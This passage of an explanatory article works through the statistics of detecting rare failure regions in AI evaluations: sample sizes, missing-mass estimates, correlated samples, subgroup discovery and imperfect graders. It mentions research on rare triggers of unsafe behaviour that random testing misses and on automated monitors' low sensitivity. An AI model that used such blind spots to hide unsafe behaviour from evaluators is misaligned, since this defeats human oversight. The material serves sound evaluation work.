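The smallest subclass in the table is 60 times as large as the region in the running example. The hip fracture test contained 643 fractures, so a subclass with a mass of 0.001 would have contributed 0.64 cases on average. The study would probably have missed such a subclass even if the model failed on every case in it.

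## How many random samples does it take to see the region at all?

Each randomly drawn input falls outside a region with probability 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so the probability that all n of them fall outside is

P(no input from the region) = (1 − ε)^n

For a subclass with ε = 0.001, a test with 643 cases, like the hip fracture test, has a probability of about 0.53 of missing it completely.

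An evaluator who accepts a miss probability of at most α needs (1 − ε)^n ≤ α. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln α. Because ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/α)/ε

The approximation works because ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε when ε is small. For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, so a 95% chance of sampling at least one input from the region takes about 3/ε inputs. In the running example, the exact formula gives 2,995 inputs for a 95% chance and 4,603 for 99%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same rule for rare inputs that trigger unsafe behaviour in an otherwise safe model. Its figures, 2,996 and 4,606, are slightly higher because they come from the approximate formula.

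A sample of 1,000 inputs contains one from the region on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. Doubling the sample to 2,000 lowers that chance to 0.37², or about 14%. Because the draws are independent, an evaluator who has drawn 2,995 inputs without finding a region that exists is no more likely to find it on the next draw than on the first.

Each draw shows a failure from the region with probability εq, so an evaluator who wants to see one replaces ε by εq:

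n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − εq) ≈ ln(1/α)/(εq)

If only half the inputs in the region fail (q = 0.5), the requirement doubles to 5,990 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The table gives the number of inputs needed for a 95% or 99% chance of at least one failure from the region. Entries above 10,000 are approximate. Every input from the region fails when q = 1, so the two q = 1 columns also give the number needed for the same chance of sampling at least one input from the region, whatever its failure rate.

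| Region mass ε | q = 1, 95% | q = 1, 99% | q = 0.5, 95% | q = 0.5, 99% | q = 0.1, 95% | q = 0.1, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 598 | 919 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5,990 | 9,209 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 60,000 | 92,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 600,000 | 920,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6 million | 9.2 million | 30 million | 46 million |

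The number of inputs needed grows tenfold if the region is ten times smaller, or if its failure rate is ten times lower. Raising the certainty from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more inputs. The running example needs 5,990 inputs, far fewer than the 260,000 needed to detect the region from the average failure rate. However, only about three of the roughly 63 failures among those 5,990 inputs would come from the region.

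Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also calculates that 299 prompts are needed for harmful responses that occur 1% of the time, and notes that AdvBench, a safety benchmark of 520 prompts, is large enough for that rate. A random sample of 520 inputs has a 95% chance of including a failure only if such failures occur on at least 0.57% of inputs. In the running example, a sample of that size would contain no failure from the region 77% of the time.

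Missing the region also limits how well anyone can predict the failure rate in use. Srivastava considers a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically outside the region. Suppose the unsafe model always fails inside it and the safe one never fails. Any method of estimating the failure rate in use from n random test inputs has an average error of at least (ε′/4)(1 − ε)^n on one of the two models, where ε is the region's share of test inputs and ε′ is its share of inputs in use. With ε = 0.001, ε′ = 0.05 and 1,000 test inputs, this minimum is about half a percentage point. If ε′ is close to 1, it is about 9 points. Srivastava's example of a large ε′ is a self-driving car that met little snow in testing and whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

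### Several sightings

One failure gives little clue to what it might have in common with others, so an evaluator may want two or three from the same region. The number of inputs from the region in a sample of n has a binomial distribution with mean λ = nε. When ε is small, the Poisson distribution, which depends only on λ, is a very good approximation:

P(exactly j inputs from the region) ≈ e^(−λ) λ^j / j!

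An evaluator sees fewer than two inputs from the region with probability e^(−λ)(1 + λ), and fewer than three with probability e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2). Setting these probabilities to 0.05 shows that a 95% chance of seeing at least two requires λ ≈ 4.7, and at least three requires λ ≈ 6.3. The required sample size is λ/ε, or λ/(εq) if the evaluator needs to see that many failures rather than that many inputs from the region.

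| At least this many | λ for a 95% chance | Inputs needed to draw that many from the region | Inputs needed to see that many failures from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4,700 | 9,500 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 15,700 | 31,400 |

The last two columns use the running example. Seeing the region ten times takes only about five times as many inputs as seeing it once, because larger counts vary less relative to their size and so need a proportionally smaller margin against bad luck.

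### Many regions

A model may have more than one failure region. With 2,995 random inputs, an evaluator has a 95% chance of sampling any particular region of mass 0.001 at least once. If there are 100 such regions, the evaluator will miss five of them on average and has less than a 1% chance of sampling them all.

To meet all K regions, each with a mass of at least ε, the evaluator can add up the separate miss probabilities. The chance of missing at least one region is never more than this sum, which is at most K(1 − ε)^n and therefore at most Ke^(−nε). Setting Ke^(−nε) equal to α gives a sufficient sample size:

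n = ln(K/α)/ε

Sampling every one of 100 regions of mass 0.001 with 95% probability takes about 7,600 inputs, only two and a half times the number for one region. Even if 1,000 such regions made up the whole test distribution, 9,900 inputs would be enough. The calculation still works if the regions overlap. To see a failure from each region, the evaluator again replaces ε with the smallest εq among the regions.

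This formula requires K and ε, which an evaluator seldom knows. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, avoids both. It estimates the *missing mass*, the probability that the next draw will be of a kind not yet seen, by

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once)/n

Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 inputs, finds 105 failures and sorts them into kinds, 20 of which occur only once. The estimated probability that the next input will produce a new kind of failure is 20/10,000 = 0.002.

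To see why this works, let kind i have probability pᵢ. The probability that kind i is absent from the first n draws and appears on the next is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n, and the expected missing mass is the sum of this expression over all kinds. The probability that kind i appears exactly once in n draws is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1), so the estimate, which is the number of kinds seen once divided by n, has as its expected value the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1). The two sums differ only in the exponent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that the estimate is on average too high by at most 1/n.

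A small average error does not make a single estimate reliable. The same paper quotes a general guarantee that, with 95% probability, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(80)/n). For 10,000 inputs this is about 5 percentage points, far more than the estimate of 0.2%. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee holds for every possible distribution, but the guarantee can't rule out a rare kind of failure.

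An estimate of 0.002 is also large enough to include the region in the running example, which produces failures at a rate of only 0.0005. The missing mass is a total, so it could come from one unseen region or from hundreds of unrelated failures.

The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides failures into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses the method to estimate how much of the world a dataset covers too thinly. The study divided the same 1,533 recordings from wearable motion sensors first by activity, then also by the sensor's tilt, and then by how vigorous the movement was. The number of distinct states rose from 14 to 44 to 78, and the share of the data in thinly covered states also rose.

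Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, apply the idea to real sessions with coding agents. They had a language model describe what went wrong in each failed session and grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds of failure. At the start, when every kind is new, the missing mass equals the failure rate, which was about 0.15. That is about 740 failed sessions among the 4,961 they sampled from, or fewer than 1.4 per kind. Because the kinds were so narrow, new ones kept appearing for a long time, and the missing mass fell only slowly, to below 0.1.

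Developers who check the estimate repeatedly and stop as soon as it looks low enough are more likely to stop at a value that is low by chance. Li and colleagues also address this problem. They imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the missing mass is below some value u. A session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + cu, and a session with one multiplies it by 1 − c(1 − u), where c is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the missing mass is R, the average multiplier is 1 + c(u − R). As long as R is at least u, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If it does, the developer can conclude that the missing mass is below u. This conclusion remains valid later because the missing mass can only fall as more kinds appear.

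The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times. It needed an average of 3,045 coding sessions to certify, at 95% confidence, that the missing mass was below 0.1. Using an automated judge and checking only some of its labels reduced the number of fully reliable labels needed to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

### Fresh inputs or repeated answers?

An evaluator who can collect 3,000 answers could ask the model one question 3,000 times, ask 3,000 questions once each, or do something in between. New questions are always at least as good as repeats for seeing a failure from the region, provided that each answer takes the same resources to collect.

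To prove this, let s(x) be the chance that one answer to x shows a failure from the region, which equals the failure probability r(x) inside the region and 0 outside it. If the evaluator draws one random input X and collects t independent answers to it, the probability that none shows such a failure is E[(1 − s(X))^t], where E denotes the average over the test distribution. For n inputs with t answers each, the probability of seeing no such failure is (E[(1 − s(X))^t])^n. For nt fresh inputs answered once each, it is (E[1 − s(X)])^(nt).

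Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The function z^t is convex for z between 0 and 1, so

E[(1 − s(X))^t] ≥ (E[1 − s(X)])^t

Raising both sides to the power n shows that sampling repeated answers misses the failures at least as often as sampling fresh inputs. The two methods miss equally often only if t = 1 or every input has the same s.

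If the first answer to an input shows no failure from the region, that input is less likely than a fresh one to belong to the region. In the running example, a second answer to that input is therefore only half as likely to show such a failure as an answer to a fresh input.

When every input in the region fails with the same probability q, the miss probability is (1 − ε + ε(1 − q)^t)^n. The table shows different ways to divide 3,000 answers in the running example.

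| Inputs | Answers per input | Chance of seeing no failure from the region |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 22% |
| 1,500 | 2 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 42% |
| 600 | 5 | 56% |
| 300 | 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 100 | 97% |

If a sample of 300 inputs contains none from the region, collecting more answers to those inputs cannot reveal the failures. The miss probability therefore cannot fall below 0.999^300, or 74%, however many times each input is repeated. Repeats do less harm when q is low. With q = 0.1, 3,000 fresh inputs miss the failures 74% of the time, and 300 inputs with ten answers each miss them 82% of the time.

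Repeating an input can be worthwhile if a new input costs more than another answer, for instance because an expert has to write it. With q = 0.5, getting a second answer to each input then catches more failures for the same money. A third answer is worthwhile once an input costs more than four answers, and a fourth once it costs more than eleven.

### Near-duplicates and effective sample size

Variants of one template behave much like repeats, as in Qiu's mathematics problems. If each template lies entirely inside or entirely outside the region, 3,000 prompts from 100 randomly drawn templates miss the running example's region about 90% of the time, while 3,000 unrelated prompts miss it 5% of the time.

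Statisticians express this loss through the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. Suppose a test has N answers in equal groups of t, where a group contains repeats of one prompt or variants of one template. Then

effective sample size = N/(1 + (t − 1)ρ)

The *intraclass correlation* ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If ρ = 0, each answer counts as a full observation, and if ρ = 1, all the answers in a group agree and the whole group counts as one. The denominator is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

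Near-duplicate questions can greatly reduce the effective sample size of a large benchmark. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the average intraclass correlation was 0.896, so the design effect was about 40. The benchmark's roughly 5,000 questions are therefore equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent ones, just over one per rule. Accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

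The same correction applies to repeated answers. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same pass-or-fail result all five times. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744, so a typical model's 495 runs with one prompt gave as much information as about 124 independent runs. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. For a different set of results, *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that 256 answers per problem give only as much information about the average score as about two independent observations, and recommends adding problems instead.

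An effective sample size applies only to the quantity whose variance was used to calculate it. In the running example with 300 inputs and ten answers each, the intraclass correlation for all failures is only 0.023, because most failures are scattered background errors. For estimating the average failure rate, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 2,500 independent ones. For failures from the region alone, the intraclass correlation is almost exactly q, or 0.5, and the effective sample size is about 545. The actual probability of missing the region is 74%, the same as for 600 fresh inputs. An evaluator who measured the correlation on overall scores would greatly overestimate the chance of seeing the region, and can't measure the right correlation before finding the region.

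Inputs can also be related because they follow one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how a system's successive inputs can enter a failure region and stay there for a while. An autonomous vehicle, for example, may make a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. Messages in one conversation can be related in the same way. Suppose a conversation that enters the region stays there for five messages on average. An evaluator who samples long runs of consecutive messages then needs about five times as many, some 15,000 instead of 3,000, for a 95% chance of including at least one message from the region in the running example. Taking one random message from each of many unrelated conversations avoids this problem.

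### What repeated answers are good for

Sampling repeated answers to the same prompt is the right choice when the question is about particular inputs. If the model sometimes fails on a prompt, the chance of seeing at least one failure rises towards 100% with more answers. This matters for prompts that many people send, or that an automated system sends repeatedly.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* shows that five answers per prompt can be enough to estimate a model's average failure rate but too few to show which prompts can fail. With five answers to each of 5,694 safety prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe responses 7.50% of the time, and 771 prompts produced at least one. With 150 answers each, the rate was 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate stayed at 0.63% while the number of such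 prompts rose from 84 to 290.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, collecting up to 100 answers to each prompt. Some prompts that had looked safe after three answers failed later, and for every model the share of prompts with no failures was smaller after the longer test. This design suits its purpose of measuring how reliably a model handles known prompts, but it would be a poor way to search for unknown regions. Ninety random inputs would include none from a region of mass 0.001 about 91% of the time, while 9,000 fresh inputs, answered once each for the same total number of answers, would show no failure from the region only about 1% of the time. Broadwater also warns that repeated answers may not be fully independent, since server conditions can affect several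 at once.

A few repeats also let an evaluator measure the intraclass correlation, which is impossible with only one answer per problem. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem for this, and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

### Ninety empty cells

An experiment with too few samples can make a rare event look like a change in behaviour. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small language models call a software tool repeatedly, and made the tool fail at random at eight rates, from one call in five to one in 10,000. Mao predicted that as failures became rarer, the models' explanations of them would first grow longer and then collapse.

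Each rate had 30 cells, one for each combination of three models, five ways of asking for an explanation and two levels of information about the tool's results. At the three lowest rates, each cell had only 50 trials, and none of the 90 cells had a failure, which is unsurprising given the formula.

| Failure rate of the tool | Chance that 50 trials contain no failure | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one |
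|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0005 | 97.5% | 5,990 |
| 0.0001 | 99.5% | 30,000 |

Mao used the same random seed for every cell at a given rate, so the 90 empty cells very probably shared just three independent schedules of failures, each with 50 trials. The chance that all three schedules contained no failure was 92%, so the 90 empty cells are probably not much stronger evidence than one. If the cells had been independent, they would have contained 4,500 separate trials, and the chance that all of them came up empty would have been only about 9%.

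In an early version of the analysis, missing data at the lowest rates looked like the predicted collapse. Mao calls this an *empty-tail artifact* and recommends counting the events in each cell before interpreting a curve. Waiting for natural failures at the lowest rate would have taken about 30,000 trials per cell, too many for the laptop running the models, so Mao instead placed exactly one failure in each of the 90 cells. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations at the three lowest rates averaged 17 to 19 words, and the collapse disappeared.

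## How many more samples does it take to recognise the region and measure it?

In the running example, it takes about 6,000 random inputs to see one failure from the region. Measuring how often the model fails there takes about 16 times as many, even if every input is labelled as inside or outside the region.

### Measuring a labelled region

With m inputs from inside the region, the 95% margin of error for q is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96√(q(1 − q)/m). Setting this to 0.1 with q = 0.5 gives

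m = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.1² ≈ 96

One random draw in a thousand falls in the region, so collecting 96 such inputs takes about 96,000 draws. That many draws will usually yield between 77 and 115 inputs from the region, which keeps the margin between 0.09 and 0.11. A margin of 0.2 needs 24,000 draws, and a margin of 0.05 needs 384,000. If the label depends only on the input, as the language of a question does, the model has to answer only the inputs that fall in the region.

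Showing that the region is worse than the rest takes far fewer samples than measuring q. If three inputs each have a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is only 3%, so a failure among three inputs from the region suggests that its failure rate is higher. About 3,200 random draws contain three inputs from the region on average, and they include a failure from the region 80% of the time.

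### Which failures belong together?

Without a label, the evaluator has to pick out the region's five failures from about 105 failures in 10,000 inputs. Those five may look like the others when read one at a time, but they stand out because they share a property that very few inputs have. For example, if the region consists of questions in one dialect, the model fails on five of the roughly ten inputs in that dialect, compared with an average of 0.1 failures in ten ordinary inputs.

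A vaguer description can make the same five failures harder to detect. Suppose the evaluator notices only that all five questions are long, and a tenth of all questions are long. About ten of the background failures will also be on long questions. The evaluator then sees 15 failures among long questions, compared with an expected 10.5, and a count that high occurs by chance about one time in nine.

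The next table shows how many random inputs it takes to detect that the described group fails more often than the 1% background rate. Each description covers the whole region, the false alarm rate is at most 5%, and the chance of missing the difference is 20%.

| Share of all inputs that fit the description | Random inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 260,000 |
| 10% | 31,000 |
| 1% | 7,300 |
| 0.1% (exactly the region) | 3,200 |

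The first row shows the test of the average failure rate. A narrower description still covers all the region's failures but excludes most of the background failures that obscure them.

### Testing many candidate groups

These figures apply when the evaluator chose one description before seeing the results. If the evaluator instead tries G groups, each with probability c of looking bad by chance, the probability that at least one does is at most Gc. Keeping c below 0.05/G therefore keeps that probability below 5%.

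The table shows the chance of various numbers of failures in a group of ten inputs if the model fails on 1.05% of inputs everywhere. The last column divides 5% by that chance.

| Failures among the ten inputs | Chance of at least that many | Candidate groups that the evaluator can test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 210 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 7,600 | 380 |
| 4 | 1 in 410,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 33 million | 1.6 million |

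Each additional failure lets the evaluator test 35 to 80 times as many groups, so the number of failures needed grows roughly with the logarithm of G, the number of groups tested.

The same logarithm appears when the evaluator wants to measure every group's failure rate at once. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with m inputs in a group, the chance of an error larger than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). Adding up this chance over G groups and setting the total to 5% gives

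2G · e^(−2mt²) = 0.05, so m = ln(40G)/(2t²)

For t = 0.1, this is 184 inputs for one group, 530 in each of a thousand groups and 875 in each of a million. The figure for one group is higher than 96 because the inequality is a guarantee for any failure rate, while the earlier formula is an approximation at q = 0.5. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) proves a more general bound of this form, which also covers overlapping groups and many models at once. For a single model, the error in each group shrinks in proportion to √(ln(G/δ)/m), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails for some group. If a group has a mass of 0.001, increasing its sample from 184 to 530 inputs takes about 346,000 more random draws.

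The correction requires knowing G. An evaluator who reads failures and thinks up explanations has no list of candidates to count, and there are 97 million ways to choose five failures out of 105. Testing the suspected group on fresh inputs avoids this problem because there is only one candidate to test. With 9,500 fresh inputs, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least two more failures from the region. That is enough evidence, because a wrongly suspected group of the same size would show two or more failures only about 0.4% of the time.

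*Measurement Under Selection* applies a two-stage check of this kind, called JANUS, to the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and uses about half the examples to select suspicious properties. It shuffles each property's labels among the examples and recalculates the differences in failure rate to estimate what chance alone would produce. It then uses the other half of the examples to confirm or reject the selected properties.

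One analysis used 115 questions from LongBench v2, a long-document benchmark. In the first half of the questions, 20 of 34 properties had failure-rate differences of at least 10 percentage points. Only one of these differences was larger than 95% of the shuffled differences, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 in the second half. The paper's main analysis confirmed nothing on this benchmark or on a second public one. SliceLine, an algorithm that searches combinations of properties for high failure rates, still returned a LongBench group with a failure rate of 93%.

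With so few examples, JANUS can easily fail to confirm real patterns. In simulations where half the examples had the property, a real difference had to be about 36 points, or 46 with the LongBench sample, for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. A region of mass 0.001 is far rarer, and would contribute an average of about 0.1 questions to a sample of 115. The shuffling method also gave more false reports than the established Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the candidates by strength of evidence and adjusts for their number. When there was no pattern to find in the LongBench data, JANUS still confirmed one 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

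### How an algorithm looks for subgroups

If nobody has a list of candidate properties, an algorithm can search for groups in the data. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a three-step method for images and similar data.

1. A separate network, trained on inputs paired with text, turns every image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar numbers, and the network can place sentences on the same scale.
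2. The algorithm fits a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of clusters. Each cluster has its own typical position, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. Images end up together if they look alike and the model errs on them in the same way. For example, a bird detector may wrongly report birds in pictures of empty sky, and those pictures can form a cluster.
3. The algorithm searches for phrases that lie close to each cluster and offers them as descriptions.

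Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew the weak group. Domino found the group in 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. The "rare" groups in these tests made up 1% to 10% of a class, so they were far larger than the region in the running example.

More recently, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, ran Domino on ordinary image classifiers with known weak groups. In the cluster that best matched each group, between 44% and 75% of the ten most typical images belonged to the group, depending on the dataset. Of all the images in the cluster, only 5% to 58% did. Looking at ten examples may therefore give a useful hint, but the failure rate of the whole cluster can be a poor estimate of q. Picking the best-matching cluster also requires already knowing the weak group. Their own method scored between 78% and 100%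 on the ten images, but it works only on networks that first predict human-named concepts, such as "dark skin", and base their final answer on those.

These datasets are also simpler than many real problems. As *GH-ESD* (2025) points out, standard tests of discovery methods mostly use image classification with simplified misleading cues, such as the background behind a bird.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a version of Domino to real chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They fitted 15 clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. Some X-ray clusters had accuracy below 60%, while most were around 90%. Grouping patients by recorded details such as age and sex revealed no such weak groups.

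The most extreme cluster contained 738 of 68,496 skin images, and the model's accuracy on it was 5%. If the cluster is a real region, it has ε ≈ 0.011 and q = 0.95. Only 17 of its lesions were malignant, so the model must have called at least 94% of the benign ones malignant. The clustering used the model's predictions as well as the images. Since malignant lesions are rare, almost any cluster of "malignant" predictions would have low accuracy, whatever its images had in common. The skin clusters did line up with visible features such as colour and size, which suggests that they were not arbitrary, but real data has no list of true subgroups to check them against.

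*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compared discovered groups with recorded details of medical images. On a scale where 1 means each group contains only one known category, groups based on the images alone scored 0.21 to 0.31 across three datasets. Groups based on maps of what the model relied on scored 0.08, 0.23 and 0.61. A method that learned from a small set of labelled images scored 0.55 to 0.81.

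None of these studies tested a region as small as 0.001 of inputs. In the X-ray study, such a region would contain about 22 of the 22,281 test images. The average cluster had about 1,500 images, so even if all 22 were in one cluster of that size, they would make up only about 1.5% of it.

### Finding takes more samples than confirming

A tester who can return to a suspicious input doesn't need to wait for random sampling to produce more inputs from the same region. Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, calculate how much this helps. They consider an endless series of populations, a small share π of which are atypical. The searcher can sample any population repeatedly before moving to the next, and wants to find one atypical population with as few samples as possible.

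Let D be the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two kinds, which measures how quickly samples tell them apart. If D is the same in both directions and the chance of a wrong choice is at most δ/(1 + δ), any method needs on average at least

(1/D) · [1/(12π) + (1/3) · ln(1/(2πδ)) − 1]

samples. The first term is the cost of finding an atypical population, and it grows in proportion to 1/π. The second is the cost of confirming it, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/(πδ). As π falls, almost all the samples go into finding.

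One of their examples is a search for a biased coin. One coin in a thousand lands heads 75% of the time, and the others land heads 25% of the time. The searcher adds 1 for each head, subtracts 1 for each tail, and discards the coin as soon as the total falls below zero. An ordinary coin lasts two flips on average. A biased coin has a one-in-three chance of being discarded, so the searcher goes through about 1,500 coins and 3,000 flips before keeping a biased one. Confirming it at an error rate of about 1% takes 11 more heads than tails, which the biased coin reaches in roughly 22 flips.

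In the running example, each input is a coin and each answer is a flip. A failure is 50 times as likely inside the region as outside it (0.5 against 0.01), while a pass is about half as likely (0.5 against 0.99). If the first answer to an input is a pass, the tester moves on to a new input. If it is a failure, the tester asks again and gives up on the input if the next six answers are all passes. The tester accepts the input as part of the region after, for example, three failures and no more than two passes. With an error rate of at most 5%, the search takes about 2,200 answers on average.

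| Purpose | Answers |
|---|---|
| First answers to fresh inputs | 2,030 |
| Repeats that dismiss about 20 background failures | 125 |
| Repeats that confirm an input from the region | 5 |

Asking every question a fixed number of times would waste most of the answers on inputs that pass. The best such plan at this error rate asks each question seven times and needs about 8,700 answers on average. Malloy and colleagues prove that, for rare populations, taking a fixed number of samples from each population increases the number of samples needed by a factor of at least about ln(1/π). Astronomers searching for radio signals from other civilisations stop early in a similar way. They test a promising signal up to five times and move on as soon as one measurement is too weak.

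Five repeats confirm that one input often fails, but the tester has to vary the input to learn which others fail with it. With the fruit field problem described earlier, a tester could change the time between harvests and check whether the failures continue, then change 43 to 44 and check whether they stop. If half the variants stay inside the region, about 25% of all the variants will fail, so a dozen variants will produce about three failures. A dozen is still very few compared with the thousands of inputs needed to find the first failure.

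This saving depends on producing new inputs close to the suspicious one, which is easy for a prompt but hard for an X-ray, because a hospital can't take ten more slightly different scans of the same patient's rare injury. Variants also work when the model always answers a given prompt the same way, but they can mislead if the tester guesses the shared property wrong and every change moves the input out of the region.

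### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the grader has made no errors. Suppose instead that it catches a fraction r of real failures, its *sensitivity*, and wrongly flags a fraction f of good answers. If the true failure rate is θ, the grader flags rθ + f(1 − θ) of all answers, and the share of flags that are real is

rθ/(rθ + f(1 − θ))

In the running example with no background failures, θ = 0.0005. If the grader has r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, real failures make up 0.00045/0.010445, or about 4%, of the answers it flags. In 10,000 answers with five real failures, it flags four or five of them, along with 100 good answers. These false flags have the same effect as a background failure rate of 1%, so the evaluator again has about 105 apparent failures, of which about five matter.

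When failures are rare, wrong flags matter much more than missed failures. Catching 90% of failures instead of all of them raises the sample needed for a 95% chance of the first hit from 5,990 to about 6,700. But for even half the flags to be real, the false flag rate f must be no higher than 0.045%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels rule-breaking posts. If 0.1% of posts break the rules, a false flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. The company therefore designs its prompts to minimise wrong flags, provided that they still catch enough violations.

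Sensitivity can still be low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on AI agents that handle customer transactions caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect present and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. At a sensitivity of r = 0.2, the running example would need about 30,000 inputs to get the first hit.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in language-model graders that search records of AI agents' work for flaws in the test, such as leaked answers. Depending on the flaw and the model, sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93%, and the false-flag rate from 3% to 16%. At a true rate of 0.0005, fewer than 1% of the flags from any of these graders would be correct. Wrong flags also clustered on a test of hacking skills, where the graders flagged almost every record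 for improper access to information, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. An evaluator could easily mistake such a cluster for a region where the model fails.

### Checking the flags

The simplest remedy is for a person to review every flagged answer. In the example, this means reading about 105 answers to find four or five real failures, or about 23 answers per failure. A second automated grader is cheaper. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, the share of real failures among answers that both flag rises from 4% to 80%. However, requiring both flags reduces the share of failures caught from 90% to 81%.

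Assuming that graders make independent mistakes is optimistic. When Mohl and colleagues looked for leaked answers, one grader wrongly flagged 16% of records and the other 5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly flag the same record only 0.8% of the time, but a rule that flagged a record only when their combined score was high enough still wrongly flagged about 4%. The rule also caught only 39% of the leaks, while the graders caught 70% and 42% separately.

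Reviewing flags doesn't find the failures that the grader passed. In the example, these make up about one in 20,000 unflagged answers, so searching for them by hand is impractical. Measuring sensitivity is also laborious, because it requires known failures. Mohl and colleagues calculate that 100 verified cases give a margin of 7 or 8 percentage points, and that finding them takes about 1,000 records when one record in ten has the flaw. At a rate of 0.0005, it would take 200,000 records. They reduced the work by checking similar numbers of flagged and unflagged records and weighting the results to match the full set, but still struggled to find 100 cases.

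Another remedy corrects the failure rate without identifying the individual failures. If the grader flags a share F of all answers, solving F = rθ + f(1 − θ) for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*:

θ = (F − f)/(r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with r and f estimated from answers that humans have also graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, that is, when the grader hardly distinguishes good answers from bad.

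When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in f, even with a good grader. With F = 0.010445 and f = 0.01, it gives the true rate of 0.0005. If the evaluator believes f is 0.009, the estimate more than triples to 0.0016, and at 0.011 it is negative. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.0001 would take about 990,000 good answers checked by hand, which is far more work than reviewing 105 flags.

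Once the evaluator has identified the region, the same grader is accurate enough to measure its failure rate. Half the answers in the region are failures, so the grader flags 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 45.5% of them. This is 4.5 percentage points too low, but that error is less than half the 10-point margin of error from sampling 96 inputs. A person can also check all 96 answers by hand.

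## What does an evaluation with no failures rule out?

A model that passes all 1,000 randomly drawn inputs may still fail on others. Passing them all is evidence only against failure rates high enough that a sample of 1,000 would probably have included a failure.

For a model with average failure rate p, the chance of a clean evaluation is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator rejects every value of p that would make this chance smaller than α. The largest value that remains is the upper confidence bound:

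(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

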